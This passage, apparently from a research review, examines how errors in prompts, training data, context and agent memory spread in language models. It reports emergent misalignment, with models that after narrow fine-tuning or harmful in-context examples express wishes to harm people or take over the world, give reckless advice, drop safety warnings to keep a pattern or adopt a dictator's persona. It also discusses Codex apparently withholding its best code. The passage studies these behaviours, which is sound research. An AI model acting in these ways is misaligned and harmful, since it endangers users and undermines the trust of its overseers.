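The ordinary wrong solutions did much less harm than the thoroughly flawed ones because a wrong answer may come from a single bad step. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and each has an independent 5 percent chance of being wrong. About 64 percent of solutions would then contain an error, but these would average only about 1.6 wrong steps, so 92 percent of their steps would still be correct. Most of the training signal in such a solution therefore comes from correct steps. In practice an early mistake also gives later steps the wrong numbers, but those steps can still demonstrate the right operation.

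The final answer also doesn't reliably show whether the reasoning is sound. Chandra and colleagues read ten of Gemma's wrong solutions and found only minor problems in six. Of ten solutions with right answers, four had fundamental flaws. One of these counted the ways to choose four courses from six, including English and at least one of two mathematics courses. It counted some combinations several times and missed others, but still reached the correct total of nine. A company that keeps only solutions with right answers would train on this one and discard an otherwise sound solution with one arithmetic error.

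Neither training study tested whether the student repeats a particular error from its training data. If a teacher model always omitted the same special case, the student could learn to omit it too, and its average accuracy might hardly change.

### Bugs in the prompt and bugs in memory

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021), which introduced OpenAI's Codex model, compared prompts containing good code with prompts containing subtly buggy code. Codex wrote buggy code more often after the buggy prompts, even though the instructions asked for correct code.

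Chen and colleagues take this as evidence of misalignment, meaning that Codex can do what the user wants but doesn't. Its results after good code show that it can write better programs. The researchers also assume that developers could easily fine-tune it to recognize a request for correct code, and infer that it can tell when a user doesn't want bugs. They think it unlikely that confusion from strange input was a large factor, because Codex had learned from plenty of poor code on GitHub and the bugs were of common types, such as off-by-one errors.

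A model that predicts how a file continues should predict more bugs after the first few, perhaps because it infers that the author is careless. A model could therefore produce this finding without withholding its best work on purpose. Chen and colleagues measured how often Codex wrote bugs of any kind, so we can't tell from their result whether it repeated the specific bugs in its prompt.

Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, asked models to finish programs that already contained an error. In one set of problems, they changed a single operator in a correct solution, such as a plus to a minus, and gave the model the code up to a later line. In another set, they used real errors from programming contests. CodeGen-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, passed the tests at these rates:

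| Pass rate (%) | Changed operators | Real contest errors |
|---|---|---|
| Correct partial program | 54.9 | 37.8 |
| Partial program removed | 9.3 | 8.6 |
| Partial program with the error | 3.1 | 4.3 |

One wrong operator in the partial program did more harm than removing the partial program. But these figures are weak evidence of copying, because the tests run the whole program, including the part from the prompt. The researchers kept only changes that made the original continuation fail, so a model that wrote exactly that continuation would fail the test without adding a bug of its own.

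Dinh and colleagues examined failed programs and found that in 90 percent of cases the model had not reacted to the error and continued with the same common code as before. Relying on its prior harmed the model here, though it would have protected the model if it had been labeling new messages. A new label doesn't depend on the earlier ones, so the model can safely ignore a bad example, but the rest of a half-finished program has to work with the error or correct it.

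Having a second model rewrite the code helped when the partial programs had changed operators. Repairing the program after completion raised the pass rate from 3.1 to 23.6 percent, and repairing the suspicious line before completion raised it to 24.9 percent. But the same methods also overrode some of the programmer's correct choices. On correct partial programs, repair after completion lowered the pass rate from 54.9 to 27.7 percent, and repair before completion lowered it to 49.6 percent.

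A model can also reproduce a bug that isn't in its prompt. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 546 bugs from the history of open-source Java projects. It gave each model the code that came before a buggy line and compared the model's next line with both the original bug and its later fix. GPT-4o wrote the exact bug in 27.8 percent of cases and the exact fix in 27.7 percent.

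Guo and colleagues counted a line as buggy if it was closer to the historical bug than to the fix. Of GPT-4o's buggy lines, 83 percent were identical to the historical bug, compared with 15 percent of Gemma-7B's. They reported an average of 44 percent for all models, although their figures for the seven models average about 37 percent.

Each prompt stopped before the bug, so the models can't have copied the buggy line from the prompt. They may have memorized it from their training data, because both the buggy and the fixed versions are public. On a set of more recent bugs, which the models were less likely to have seen in training, GPT-4o wrote the exact bug in only 6 percent of cases. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the two sets differ in more than age. A model may also make the same mistake as a programmer without having seen it, if the surrounding code makes it an easy one. In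 one case, a programmer and GPT-3.5 both used the variable `p1` where the code needed `p2`.

Dinh and colleagues, by contrast, created their bugs themselves by changing operators, so the models can't have memorized them. Neither study tested copying directly, which would mean putting a newly invented bug in a finished example function, then asking for a different function in which the same bug could occur.

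### Mistakes marked as mistakes

In all of these experiments, nothing in the prompt or the training data marks the errors as errors. The same is usually true of a model's own earlier errors in a conversation. Marking a mistake gives the model information it would otherwise have to infer. *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Chia et al., 2023) tests this by pairing valid reasoning with invalid reasoning, which is made by shuffling the numbers and equations in a correct solution.

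In *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context*, Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues (2025) used real mistakes instead. Each of their eight examples had a mathematics question, a weaker model's wrong solution labeled "Incorrect", and a right solution labeled "Correct". They tested seven models on solving new problems, editing wrong solutions, and judging whether a solution or a single step was right. These prompts beat prompts with only correct solutions in 85 percent of the combinations of model, dataset and task.

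The average gain was 1.6 points for solving new problems, 4.4 for editing and 5.6 for judging whole solutions, but gains varied a lot between models. On GSM8K problems, the updated Command R+'s score rose from 75.6 to 86.3 percent, while the original Command R's fell from 63.1 to 60.5.

Wrong solutions also make a prompt longer, so Alazraki and colleagues compared their eight pairs with fourteen correct solutions of about the same total length. The pairs still gave better results in over 80 percent of comparisons. Adding an explanation of each mistake usually made the results worse, and they think this is because the explanations constrained the model too much. They didn't test the same wrong solutions without the headings, so we don't know how much of the benefit depends on marking them as wrong.

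A similar idea failed for labels. In *Corrective In-Context Learning* (2025), Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense gave four models eight examples, each with a text, the model's own predicted label and the correct label. The new text also came with the model's first prediction, and the model had to give the correct label. The researchers varied how many of the eight predictions were wrong. These are the scores (macro-averaged F1) for Llama-3.1-8B on customer reviews with two possible labels:

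| Wrong predictions among the examples | Ordinary prompt, same examples | Prompt with predictions and corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.2 | 93.2 |
| 25% | 92.0 | 91.8 |
| 50% | 93.5 | 83.6 |
| 75% | 91.1 | 55.7 |
| 100% | 91.1 | 8.0 |

The model seems to have learned a rule about the two label lines instead of learning from the mistakes, though Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense conclude that the corrections confuse it. In the last row, every example changes the predicted label, so "change the label" is a rule that fits the whole prompt. The first predictions were right about 91 percent of the time, so a model that changed all of them would score about 9, close to the actual 8.0. In the first row, no example changes the prediction, and a model that repeats its first prediction gets the same score as before.

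That shortcut wasn't available when Alazraki and colleagues asked models to solve a new problem, because there was no first attempt to change. Their editing task did include a first attempt, but it was always wrong, so changing it was correct. In the corrective prompts, the examples were misleading about how often the first prediction was wrong. Prompts with a realistic share of errors, between 0 and 25 percent for these reviews, avoided most of the harm but brought no benefit.

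Wrong solutions can also be more informative than wrong labels. A wrong solution next to a right one can show which step failed and what should replace it, while a wrong label shows only that one answer is wrong. If there are only two possible labels, the correct one already implies that. For the company that sorts customer messages, "predicted billing, correct cancellation" adds little to the label "cancellation", but a sentence of reasoning that mistakes a disputed charge for a billing request would show where the reviewer went wrong.

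Difficult examples are a less likely cause. The corrective prompts with many errors had to use texts that the model had misjudged, but the same texts did little harm in ordinary prompts. Model size may have contributed, since Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense mainly used models with 6 to 8 billion parameters, while all but one of the models in the mathematics study had at least 35 billion (the size of the other is not public). However, preliminary tests of the corrective prompts on a 70-billion-parameter Llama gave similar results to the smaller models, so the first prediction beside each new text is the more likely cause.

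## How errors accumulate over long tasks

Suppose the software company pastes its customer messages into one conversation, and the model labels each message as it arrives. By the hundredth message, the context contains the reviewer's 20 examples and 99 messages that the model labeled itself, about five times as many. If the model treats labeled messages as evidence of how to continue, most of that evidence now comes from its own earlier labels.

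### The model as its own demonstrator

Errors compound in behavioral cloning because one deviation can put the clone in a situation its demonstrator never encountered. A prompted model has the same problem, but its deviation also stays in the context, where it looks like part of the behavior to continue. The chance of error can therefore rise even if the next step is as easy and familiar as the last. This second problem can also affect a fine-tuned language model, since it too reads its own earlier output.

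Dalal and Misra's formula for predicting a careless demonstrator gives a simple model of how errors accumulate. Suppose a learner's prior is worth ten labels, one of them wrong, and the learner samples its own labels and counts each one as evidence. Its first label is wrong with probability 1/10. If it makes that error, the chance of a second rises to 2/11, or 18 percent. After three errors in a row, the chance of another is 4/13, or 31 percent. If the first label is right, the chance of an error on the second falls to 1/11, or 9 percent.

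Averaged over many runs, however, this learner's error rate stays at exactly 10 percent for every label, because the many good starts offset the few bad ones (the martingale property from earlier). So an ideal Bayesian that imitated itself would vary more from run to run but wouldn't get worse on average. If a real model's average accuracy falls during a task, either errors affect it more than correct answers do, or something else makes later steps harder.

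The learner is also wrong to count its own labels as evidence, since its guesses about what the reviewer would do add no new information about the reviewer. *LMAct* (Ruoss, Pardo and colleagues, 2025) mentions a related problem called self-delusion, which arises when a model imitates an expert who has information the model lacks.

### Errors in a running sum

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) measured the loop with a very simple task. The prompt lists 100 common five-letter words, each with a number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the user names one word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total and outputs only the new total. A turn counts as correct if the model updates its previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong, so one error doesn't automatically make every later turn count as wrong.

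If every turn succeeded independently with probability $p$, a model would complete $H$ turns without error with probability $p^H$. At 99 percent accuracy per turn, it would have an even chance of completing about 69 turns. Most of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models in the study, which had 4 to 32 billion parameters, were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than an even chance of completing 15 turns, which corresponds to an average accuracy of about 95.5 percent per turn. Accuracy per turn fell as the conversation went on.

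Either the length of the context or the errors in it could explain this decline. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than on the first turn even with an error-free history, so length alone causes some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, an effect they call self-conditioning.

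Larger models handled long tasks much better. After an error-free history, three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect at turn 100. But errors in the history lowered their accuracy too, so scale alone doesn't remove self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at finding the most likely continuation of a text, which may include more mistakes if the text already contains many. That would fit evidence that larger models follow flipped labels more readily.

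Greedy decoding doesn't solve the problem either. Accuracy over many turns fell in much the same way at temperature zero, so a wrong total had evidently become the most probable answer at some turns. Taking the most common of several totals sampled from Gemma3-12B helped only slightly.

A wrong value can also persist without any new error. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B process 400 records in a row and number each reply. Without interference, the model made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. Shortly after step 100, Serval added 10 to the number in one of the model's past replies. In all 20 runs, the count was still 10 too high about 20 steps later. By Sinha and colleagues' scoring, those later steps would all be correct, because the model added one each time. This differs from self-conditioning, in which the model gets worse at the step itself.

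Errors can also increase for reasons unrelated to copying. In Serval's task, the model also had to report any record it had seen before. In one set of runs, it wrongly reported a new record as a repeat once in the first 200 steps and 39 times in the next 200, though both halves had about the same number of new records. The growing list of records to remember or the longer context could explain the increase.

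### Repeating an earlier answer

In the running sum, each turn usually has a new correct answer, so an old total is rarely worth copying. In ordinary conversations, users often repeat a question, and the context then already contains an answer to it. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in this situation. They either had the user suggest a wrong answer or inserted it as the model's own earlier reply, and nobody corrected it. They use "pigeonholing" to mean the way such a context narrows a model's answers.

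They measured these scores on 43 problems about geometric shapes:

| Accuracy (%) | No wrong answer in context | Two earlier wrong replies | Wrong suggestion from user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6 | 16.6 | 17.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.6 | 79.3 | 68.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.9 | 38.1 | 41.3 |

Nam and colleagues report this as an average fall of 38 percent in math, relative to the models' original scores. The average loss is 20 to 22 points, but losses varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost only 5 points after replies presented as its own.

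In coding, the same three models' scores fell by 40 percent on average, again in relative terms. But each model was tested only on 50 problems it had failed on its first attempt, so the result suggests that failed code in the context makes a retry less likely to succeed. The test didn't measure how much a wrong program would lower a model's score on problems it can usually solve.

Repetition makes the effect stronger. The researchers tested this on three small open models, with one to five copies of a wrong reply in the context. These are averages over six multiple-choice tests:

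| Accuracy (%) | No wrong reply | One | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.0 | 48.1 | 41.4 | 37.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 41.2 | 24.2 | 18.8 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.1 | 58.8 | 52.3 | 49.3 |

One wrong reply lowered the models' original scores by 10 to 41 percent, and five lowered them by 24 to 62 percent. Every model lost at least another 14 percent of its original score when the number of wrong replies rose from one to five.

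On GPQA Diamond, Nam and colleagues found that most of the models' wrong answers matched the wrong answer the researchers had inserted. Across seven small models, 45 to 87 percent of wrong answers matched after two inserted copies, and 75 to 99 percent matched after ten. A model choosing at random among the three wrong options would match 33 percent of the time. The inserted answers were random wrong options, so the models weren't just making mistakes they would have made anyway.

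The models copied correct answers too. Their choices on GPQA Diamond narrowed about as much after repeated right answers as after repeated wrong ones. On one set of open-ended questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an average of 49 different replies in 50 attempts, but only 8 after five copies of one of its own replies. So the models seem generally inclined to repeat what is in the context, which does harm when the context is wrong.

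A model's own earlier reply can influence it more than the user's opinion. Researchers tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on controversial yes-or-no claims. The models switched away from their usual answer 28 percent of the time when the researchers inserted a made-up earlier reply giving the opposite answer, and 18 percent of the time when the user supported the opposite answer.

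A model can often still give the correct answer after it has accepted a false one. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, chose factual questions that a model answered correctly in two wordings, then had a user insist on a false answer until the model adopted it. From that point, they asked the question again with different parts of the history removed. With the full history, Llama 3.2 3B gave the correct answer in 16 of 46 cases. With only the original question and a neutral acknowledgment, it did so in 42. For the Qwen and DeepSeek models, the difference was not statistically significant. The full history also includes the user's insistence, so Llama's result can't be attributed entirely to the model's own false reply.

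### Does thinking first prevent the loop?

Sinha and colleagues found that self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models when thinking was switched on, so that the models reasoned at length before each answer. The models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce correct results instead of likely continuations. Thinking models also usually work without the reasoning from earlier turns, which may reduce the influence of those turns on new answers. The researchers found no references to earlier answers in the models' reasoning.

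Asking Gemma 3 models to reason step by step did not have the same effect. They still got worse when the history contained more errors. This result is harder to interpret, though, because the models stopped reasoning if the history didn't include earlier reasoning, so the researchers had to generate flawed reasoning to include in the history.

In Nam and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 24 to 27 points even though it could also think before it answered. These results may be compatible. In the running sum, the context still contains the list of numbers and all the words the user has named, so a thinking model can compute the total without relying on earlier answers. Gemini, however, solved only 65 percent of the geometry problems even without interference, so it often had no reliable solution of its own to compare with the wrong answer.

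If this explanation is right, Gemini should have resisted wrong answers best on the problems it could solve reliably. Nam and colleagues' data support this. Across problems, Gemini's accuracy with a wrong answer in the context correlated at 0.7 with its accuracy without one. The correlation was 0.5 to 0.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only 0.1 to 0.2 for GPT-4.1. Nam and colleagues conclude that initial competence offers little protection, which fits GPT-4.1 and many of the small models better than it fits Gemini or Claude.

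This also fits Jiao and colleagues' results, where one corrupted example misled models that could reason in writing but had to learn the task from the examples alone. Thinking probably helps most when a model can solve the problem without the flawed material. The two studies also used different models, and Nam and colleagues limited Gemini to 2,048 tokens of thinking, which may have cut some solutions short. Testing one thinking model on easy and hard problems with different token limits would help separate these explanations.

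### Changing the history

Removing old turns from the context is the simplest remedy. Sinha and colleagues kept only the most recent turns of the running sum, and Gemma3-12B became more accurate as they kept fewer. This works because the task requires only the last total and the new word. In a programming project or a legal case, the same cut could remove essential information from much earlier.

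Asking the model to check its earlier answers worked less well. It helped Gemma 3 models at first, but the checks filled the context sooner, and accuracy later collapsed. The thinking Qwen3 models hardly benefited and sometimes made arithmetic errors while rechecking.

Serval corrected the altered count by putting the true number before every message, and all 20 runs recovered within two steps. Developers can do the same when ordinary software keeps the count. The text around the reminder can also affect the model's count, since inserting irrelevant text before every message made the model lose count in all 20 runs.

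Starting a fresh conversation removes both false claims and true corrections. Dutta and colleagues tested an automatic method that asks the question again in two fresh conversations whenever a model changes its answer, and accepts the result only if both agree. Across two models, false answers that persisted fell from 2 in 200 to zero. But in a separate test where the user's correction was right, correct answers fell from 163 in 200 to zero.

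Labeling doubtful material as unverified reduces its influence while keeping it in the context. Dutta and colleagues tested this on 167 conversations in which a model had accepted a false claim. The models repeated the false answer in 70 cases when the history stated the claim as fact, and in 13 when it quoted the claim as unverified. However, this method requires knowing which claims to label.

### Training against errors in the context

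Nam and colleagues also tried to train the tendency away. They used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model answers questions and earns a reward when its final answer is correct. In their version, the training prompts contained wrong answers, so the model had to disregard them to earn the reward. They trained models on one set of science questions for logical reasoning and another set about people's thoughts and feelings for social reasoning, then tested them on those subjects and on related tests. These are average scores with three earlier wrong replies in the context:

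| Accuracy (%) | Before training | Ordinary training | Training with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, logical | 40.2 | 39.5 | 42.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B, logical | 22.2 | 28.8 | 46.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, logical | 58.8 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, social | 42.6 | 46.3 | 62.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B, social | 15.4 | 24.8 | 62.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, social | 45.8 | 47.3 | 65.2 |

Nam and colleagues report an average gain of 43 percent over ordinary training when the wrong answer was an earlier reply, and 60 percent when it came from the user. The gains were much larger in social reasoning, and Qwen3-4B gained nothing in logical reasoning. Part of the 60 percent comes from a failure of ordinary training, which lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 72 to 14 percent on one test with wrong suggestions.

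The training may also teach the model a shortcut, which is to avoid whatever answer was given earlier. After training with errors, Gemma 2 2B answered 34 percent of GPQA Diamond questions correctly when the context contained wrong replies, but 14 percent when it contained none. A model that had learned to ignore wrong replies should score about the same in both cases. A model that had learned to avoid the earlier answer could rule out one of the four options and would score 33 percent by guessing among the other three. It would also change an earlier answer that was right. Other explanations are possible. For example, the earlier replies may have helped the model follow the required format.

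The benefit mostly disappeared when the errors were the model's own. Nam and colleagues gave the trained models up to three attempts at each question, with their earlier attempts left in the context. In five of six comparisons, training with errors improved the final score by 2 points or less over ordinary training. They explain that a model's own errors tend to occur on questions it can't solve, so disregarding them isn't enough.

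### Flawed runs in an agent's memory

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, for example by running code or clicking through a website. Sinha and colleagues used published notes on failed agent runs to estimate how often agents had kept repeating their mistakes. Their estimates are about 20 percent of failures on GAIA, a set of research questions, 33 percent in a simulated online shop and 48 percent in simulated household tasks. These are rough estimates, because an agent can repeat an action for other reasons, such as failing to find an alternative.

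Some agents also keep a memory of earlier tasks and put similar ones in the prompt as demonstrations. In 2024, it was unclear whether demonstrations helped agents much. Ruoss and colleagues gave that year's leading models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, up to 512 complete expert runs of games, puzzles and a simulated control task. More runs usually made little difference. In tic-tac-toe, o1-mini and o1-preview improved until they matched the expert at 256 runs. In the control task, which involved making a cheetah run, most models did best with one or two runs and got worse with more. The researchers call this decline "in-context interference" and do not settle on a cause.

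Nearly all the models could repeat a demonstrated run in exactly the same situation, so their difficulty was in applying it to new situations. Showing a model its own earlier actions in the current run mostly improved performance, but the models tended to repeat actions. In an Atari game where holding down the fire button produces only one shot, none of them did better than random play.

Newer agents benefit more clearly from past runs, at least when the system picks similar ones. In *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026), three models attempted household tasks, online shopping and simple science experiments with up to five of their own similar past runs in the prompt. The success rate rose in all nine combinations of model and task, and the average rose from 41 percent without those runs to 53.5 percent with them.

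An agent that learns from stored runs can also learn their mistakes. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied agents that answer questions about medical records, plan a car's path and identify network attacks. The agents, which mostly used GPT-4o-mini, started with 100 to 180 stored examples and retrieved between one and four for each new task. The researchers varied which of its own runs each agent added to its memory.

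| Success rate (%) | Medical records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new runs stored | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every run stored | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Runs approved by a language model | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Runs checked against the known answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

The agents performed worse when every run was stored than when none was, despite having more than ten times as many examples. The more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. A larger memory contains closer matches, so the agent copies past runs more faithfully, including their mistakes. Its new run then goes into the memory as another example.

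To confirm that errors in the stored runs caused the harm, Xiong and colleagues retrieved the same driving examples but replaced the agent's stored paths with correct ones. The correct paths improved performance, and their advantage grew over time when the agent stored every run. When it stored only checked runs, the advantage shrank, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent did slightly better with its own paths than with the correct ones.

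Deleting bad records helps only if the system can recognize them. Xiong and colleagues tried removing examples that had repeatedly led to poor results. When they judged results against known answers, accuracy on network attacks rose from 63.3 to 67.7 percent. When a language model judged them, accuracy fell from 60.7 to 53.1 percent. An agent in ordinary use has no known answers to check against, so deleting the right records requires information from outside the system, just as correcting a demonstrator's mistakes does in behavioral cloning.

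Many agents also store general rules that they infer from their runs, and these are harder to clean up. Suppose the company's agent infers "anything that mentions a charge is billing" and saves it. The agent then files more cancellations under billing and stores those runs too. If someone later deletes the rule, the agent can infer it again from the remaining runs. Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction. They prove only that deleting a rule leaves the runs and any later rules in place. They also found that flawed rules and later rules were associated, which is consistent with error reproduction but doesn't establish that one caused the other.

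Their remedy is for the agent to save its past runs but not the advice it derives from them. For each new task, the agent either reads similar runs directly or derives advice from them and discards it afterward. Discarding the advice gave a higher success rate than saving it in all four comparisons. With Llama 4 Scout, the agent succeeded at 54.7 percent of household tasks when it discarded its advice and 26.7 percent when it saved it. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, the difference was much smaller, 96.0 against 92.7 percent. Bad advice can still influence a run before the agent discards it, and because the agent saves that run, the error can return in later advice.

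## Whether narrow errors spread to other behavior

The errors described so far stay within the demonstrated task. Mislabeled messages in the prompt lead the model to mislabel more messages, and buggy functions lead it to write more bugs. But the software company might use the same model, with the same prompt, to answer customers' questions. If the reviewer's mistakes also led the model to give careless or harmful advice, that advice would do far more damage than a few misfiled cancellations.

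### Inferring the author

In the Bayesian account, a model infers what process produced its examples. That process is usually a person, so one mistake is evidence about that person's other habits. This may be why Codex wrote more bugs after buggy prompts. In *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), Jacob Andreas proposed more generally that a model trained to predict text can learn to represent the beliefs and goals of its likely author, and that these representations influence what the model writes.

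Models can write as someone who knows less than they do. In *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and a smaller open model to answer as different kinds of people. In one test, the models described 196 types of car, and a separate image classifier used the descriptions to identify photographs. The classifier was right about 4 percent of the time with descriptions ChatGPT wrote as a two-year-old and 54.9 percent with those it wrote as a twenty-year-old. On exam questions, both models did better as an expert in the subject than as an expert in an unrelated field. However, these prompts explicitly named the kind of person to imitate, while a mislabeled example gives only indirect evidence about its author.

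In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) apply the idea to chatbots, arguing that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, or personas, and that later training refines one of them, the helpful assistant. On this view, each training example is evidence about what sort of character would answer that question that way, and the assistant becomes more like that character. This would explain why a model trained to use archaic bird names also stated that the United States has 38 states, the number it had in the 1880s.

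Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this account is. A model might have goals that don't belong to any character, and heavier post-training could make future models less like characters. They attribute some mistakes that people rarely make, such as saying that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, to the model's limited ability to simulate a character. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute.

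### Emergent misalignment after training

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests. In unrelated conversations, the models then expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world, a result the researchers called emergent misalignment. Other researchers produced the same effect by training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested three models trained this way. The share of misaligned answers to open-ended questions was 6, 10 and 12.6 percent, compared with zero before the training.

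The persona selection model explains emergent misalignment by what the insecure code implies about its author. Someone who adds security holes that nobody asked for is more likely than most people to be malicious. But careless programmers who mean no harm also write a great deal of insecure code. If the trained model had become careless instead of hostile, the theory could have explained that too, so emergent misalignment alone is only modest evidence for the theory.

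Changing the training prompts is a better test. When the user in those prompts explicitly asks for insecure code, training on the same code doesn't make the model broadly misaligned. The code is no longer evidence of bad intentions, because a helpful programmer would also have written it on request.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2026) adds some internal evidence. It identifies a "toxic persona" feature, a pattern of activity inside the model that strongly controls the effect. Marks and colleagues point out that the same pattern is active when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters. But a model that had adopted a single malicious character should behave fairly consistently, and *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) questions whether these models do.

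### Emergent misalignment from a prompt

Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, tested whether examples in a prompt can have the same effect. They gave eleven models from the Gemini, Grok, Kimi and Qwen families 16 examples of harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, then asked open-ended questions on other subjects. GPT-4o rated the answers, and coherent answers that scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment counted as misaligned.

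Gemini 3 Pro gave misaligned answers in 21.4 percent of cases, Grok 4 in 6.4 percent and Kimi K2 Thinking in 1.6 percent. Two Qwen models gave none. Without examples, the models almost never gave misaligned answers. In a second experiment, the examples were common misconceptions and superstitions instead of harmful advice. Eight of nine models gave some misaligned answers, and Gemini 3 Pro had the highest rate, at 24.2 percent. It gave some misaligned answers after seeing only two misconceptions. In one case, it advised a person who needed money quickly to gamble their savings in a casino.

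Larger models were generally no safer. In nine comparisons within model families, the larger model had a clearly higher rate in five and a clearly lower rate in one. Reasoning before answering didn't lower the rate either. With reasoning on, it rose from 12.8 to 15.9 percent in Gemini 3 Flash and from 1.8 to 4.5 percent in Grok 4.1 Fast, although the confidence intervals overlap.

Reasoning did protect models from self-conditioning in the running-sum experiment, where it let them compute the right total. Here the models often seem to have detected that their answers were bad. Of the reasoning traces that led to misaligned answers, 67 percent included references to harm, danger or recklessness.

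Insecure code caused the original effect in training but not in prompts. Afonin and colleagues tried 64 examples on four Gemini and Qwen models, and Betley and colleagues had already tried up to 256 on GPT-4o. A likely reason is that the examples are code, while the questions call for ordinary prose. For example, after such a prompt, Qwen3 Max responded to a request for help with a hangover by writing a small web application.

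### Continuing a pattern

A model could produce all of these answers without inferring anything about an author, by treating the examples as a format or tone to continue, as a person would in a word game. Some of Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning supports this explanation. For a question about scuba diving without training, the model weighed a safety warning against the run of incorrect answers and left out the warning because it "would break the pattern".

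Instructions also had a large effect. When Afonin and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro to prioritize safety, its rate of misaligned answers after examples containing misconceptions fell from 24.2 to 1.2 percent. Telling it to prioritize the context instead raised the rate to 41.2 percent. They conclude that the model's safety training conflicts with its tendency to follow the context.

In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed Gemini 3.1 Pro the same harmful answers in different ways. The model's rate of misaligned answers to unrelated questions was 30 to 32 percentage points higher when the harmful answers were presented as earlier replies to continue than when they were presented as documents to consult. Presenting them as documents had almost no effect. Question-and-answer pairs also had no effect when the prompt labeled them as negative examples or as someone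 else's cases.

Even documents containing bad advice led to harmful answers when the prompt included an instruction to continue the style of the text. With bad financial advice, the instruction raised the rate of harmful answers from zero to 68 percent. It had no such effect when the text contained safe advice, so the harm requires both bad content and a cue to continue it.

These results rule out the idea that reading harmful text is enough by itself, but they fit both remaining explanations, because an answer that the prompt presents as someone else's is neither a pattern to continue nor evidence about who is writing the reply. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary instruction following would also explain much of what they found.

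The effect also depends heavily on the model. Grok 4.1 had smaller gaps of 11 to 13 points between the two presentations, and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 had none. Developers can therefore build models that resist such prompts, though the study doesn't establish which part of training causes the resistance.

### Harmless facts about a harmful person

The two explanations are easier to tell apart when the prompt contains no bad behavior to copy. For a 2026 forum post, *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues filled a model's prompt with biographical questions and answers about a notorious dictator. Each answer was true and harmless on its own, and none stated his political views. They then asked the model who it was and what it thought about unrelated subjects.

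The effect grew along an S-shaped curve. Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as the dictator half the time after about six facts and almost always after fifteen. Its average alignment score fell from about 92 to 53 out of 100 on five unrelated questions, and from about 91 to 74 on a broader set of 38. GPT-4.1 adopted the identity about 90 percent of the time, but its alignment score fell less. Bigelow and colleagues' formula, which describes how evidence from examples accumulates, fits the curve well.

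The examples were not hostile in tone or content, so simply continuing them should not have made a model hostile. The model had to infer whom the facts described and then draw on what it had already learned about him. In a later paper covering nine personas and thirteen models, Kim, Berczi and Ududec found that harmless personas caused almost no misalignment, even when the models adopted them fully. The behavior that spreads therefore depends on the person the examples suggest.

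This is good evidence that models can infer an author, but the models may also recognize the prompt as a request to play a character. When a reader tried to repeat the experiment, the model commented in its replies that it was looking at a profile of somebody. The researchers had seen the same thing and agreed that the effect in prompts is "largely role-play".

### How prompting compares with training

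Training seems able to spread a wider range of narrow behavior than prompts can. Berczi and colleagues also put other material from the earlier training experiments in prompts, including archaic bird names and the names of German cities. Up to 90 examples produced essentially no change in persona. The researchers suggest that a prompt needs to point to a character the model has already learned well, such as a famous person.

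Training can also make the change harder to undo. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on facts about the dictator, then put ordinary assistant answers in its prompt to counteract the training. This restored 68 percent of the lost alignment score after two passes through the training data, but only 14 percent after five. They interpret this to mean that training shifts the model's prior, so the same evidence in a prompt has less effect.

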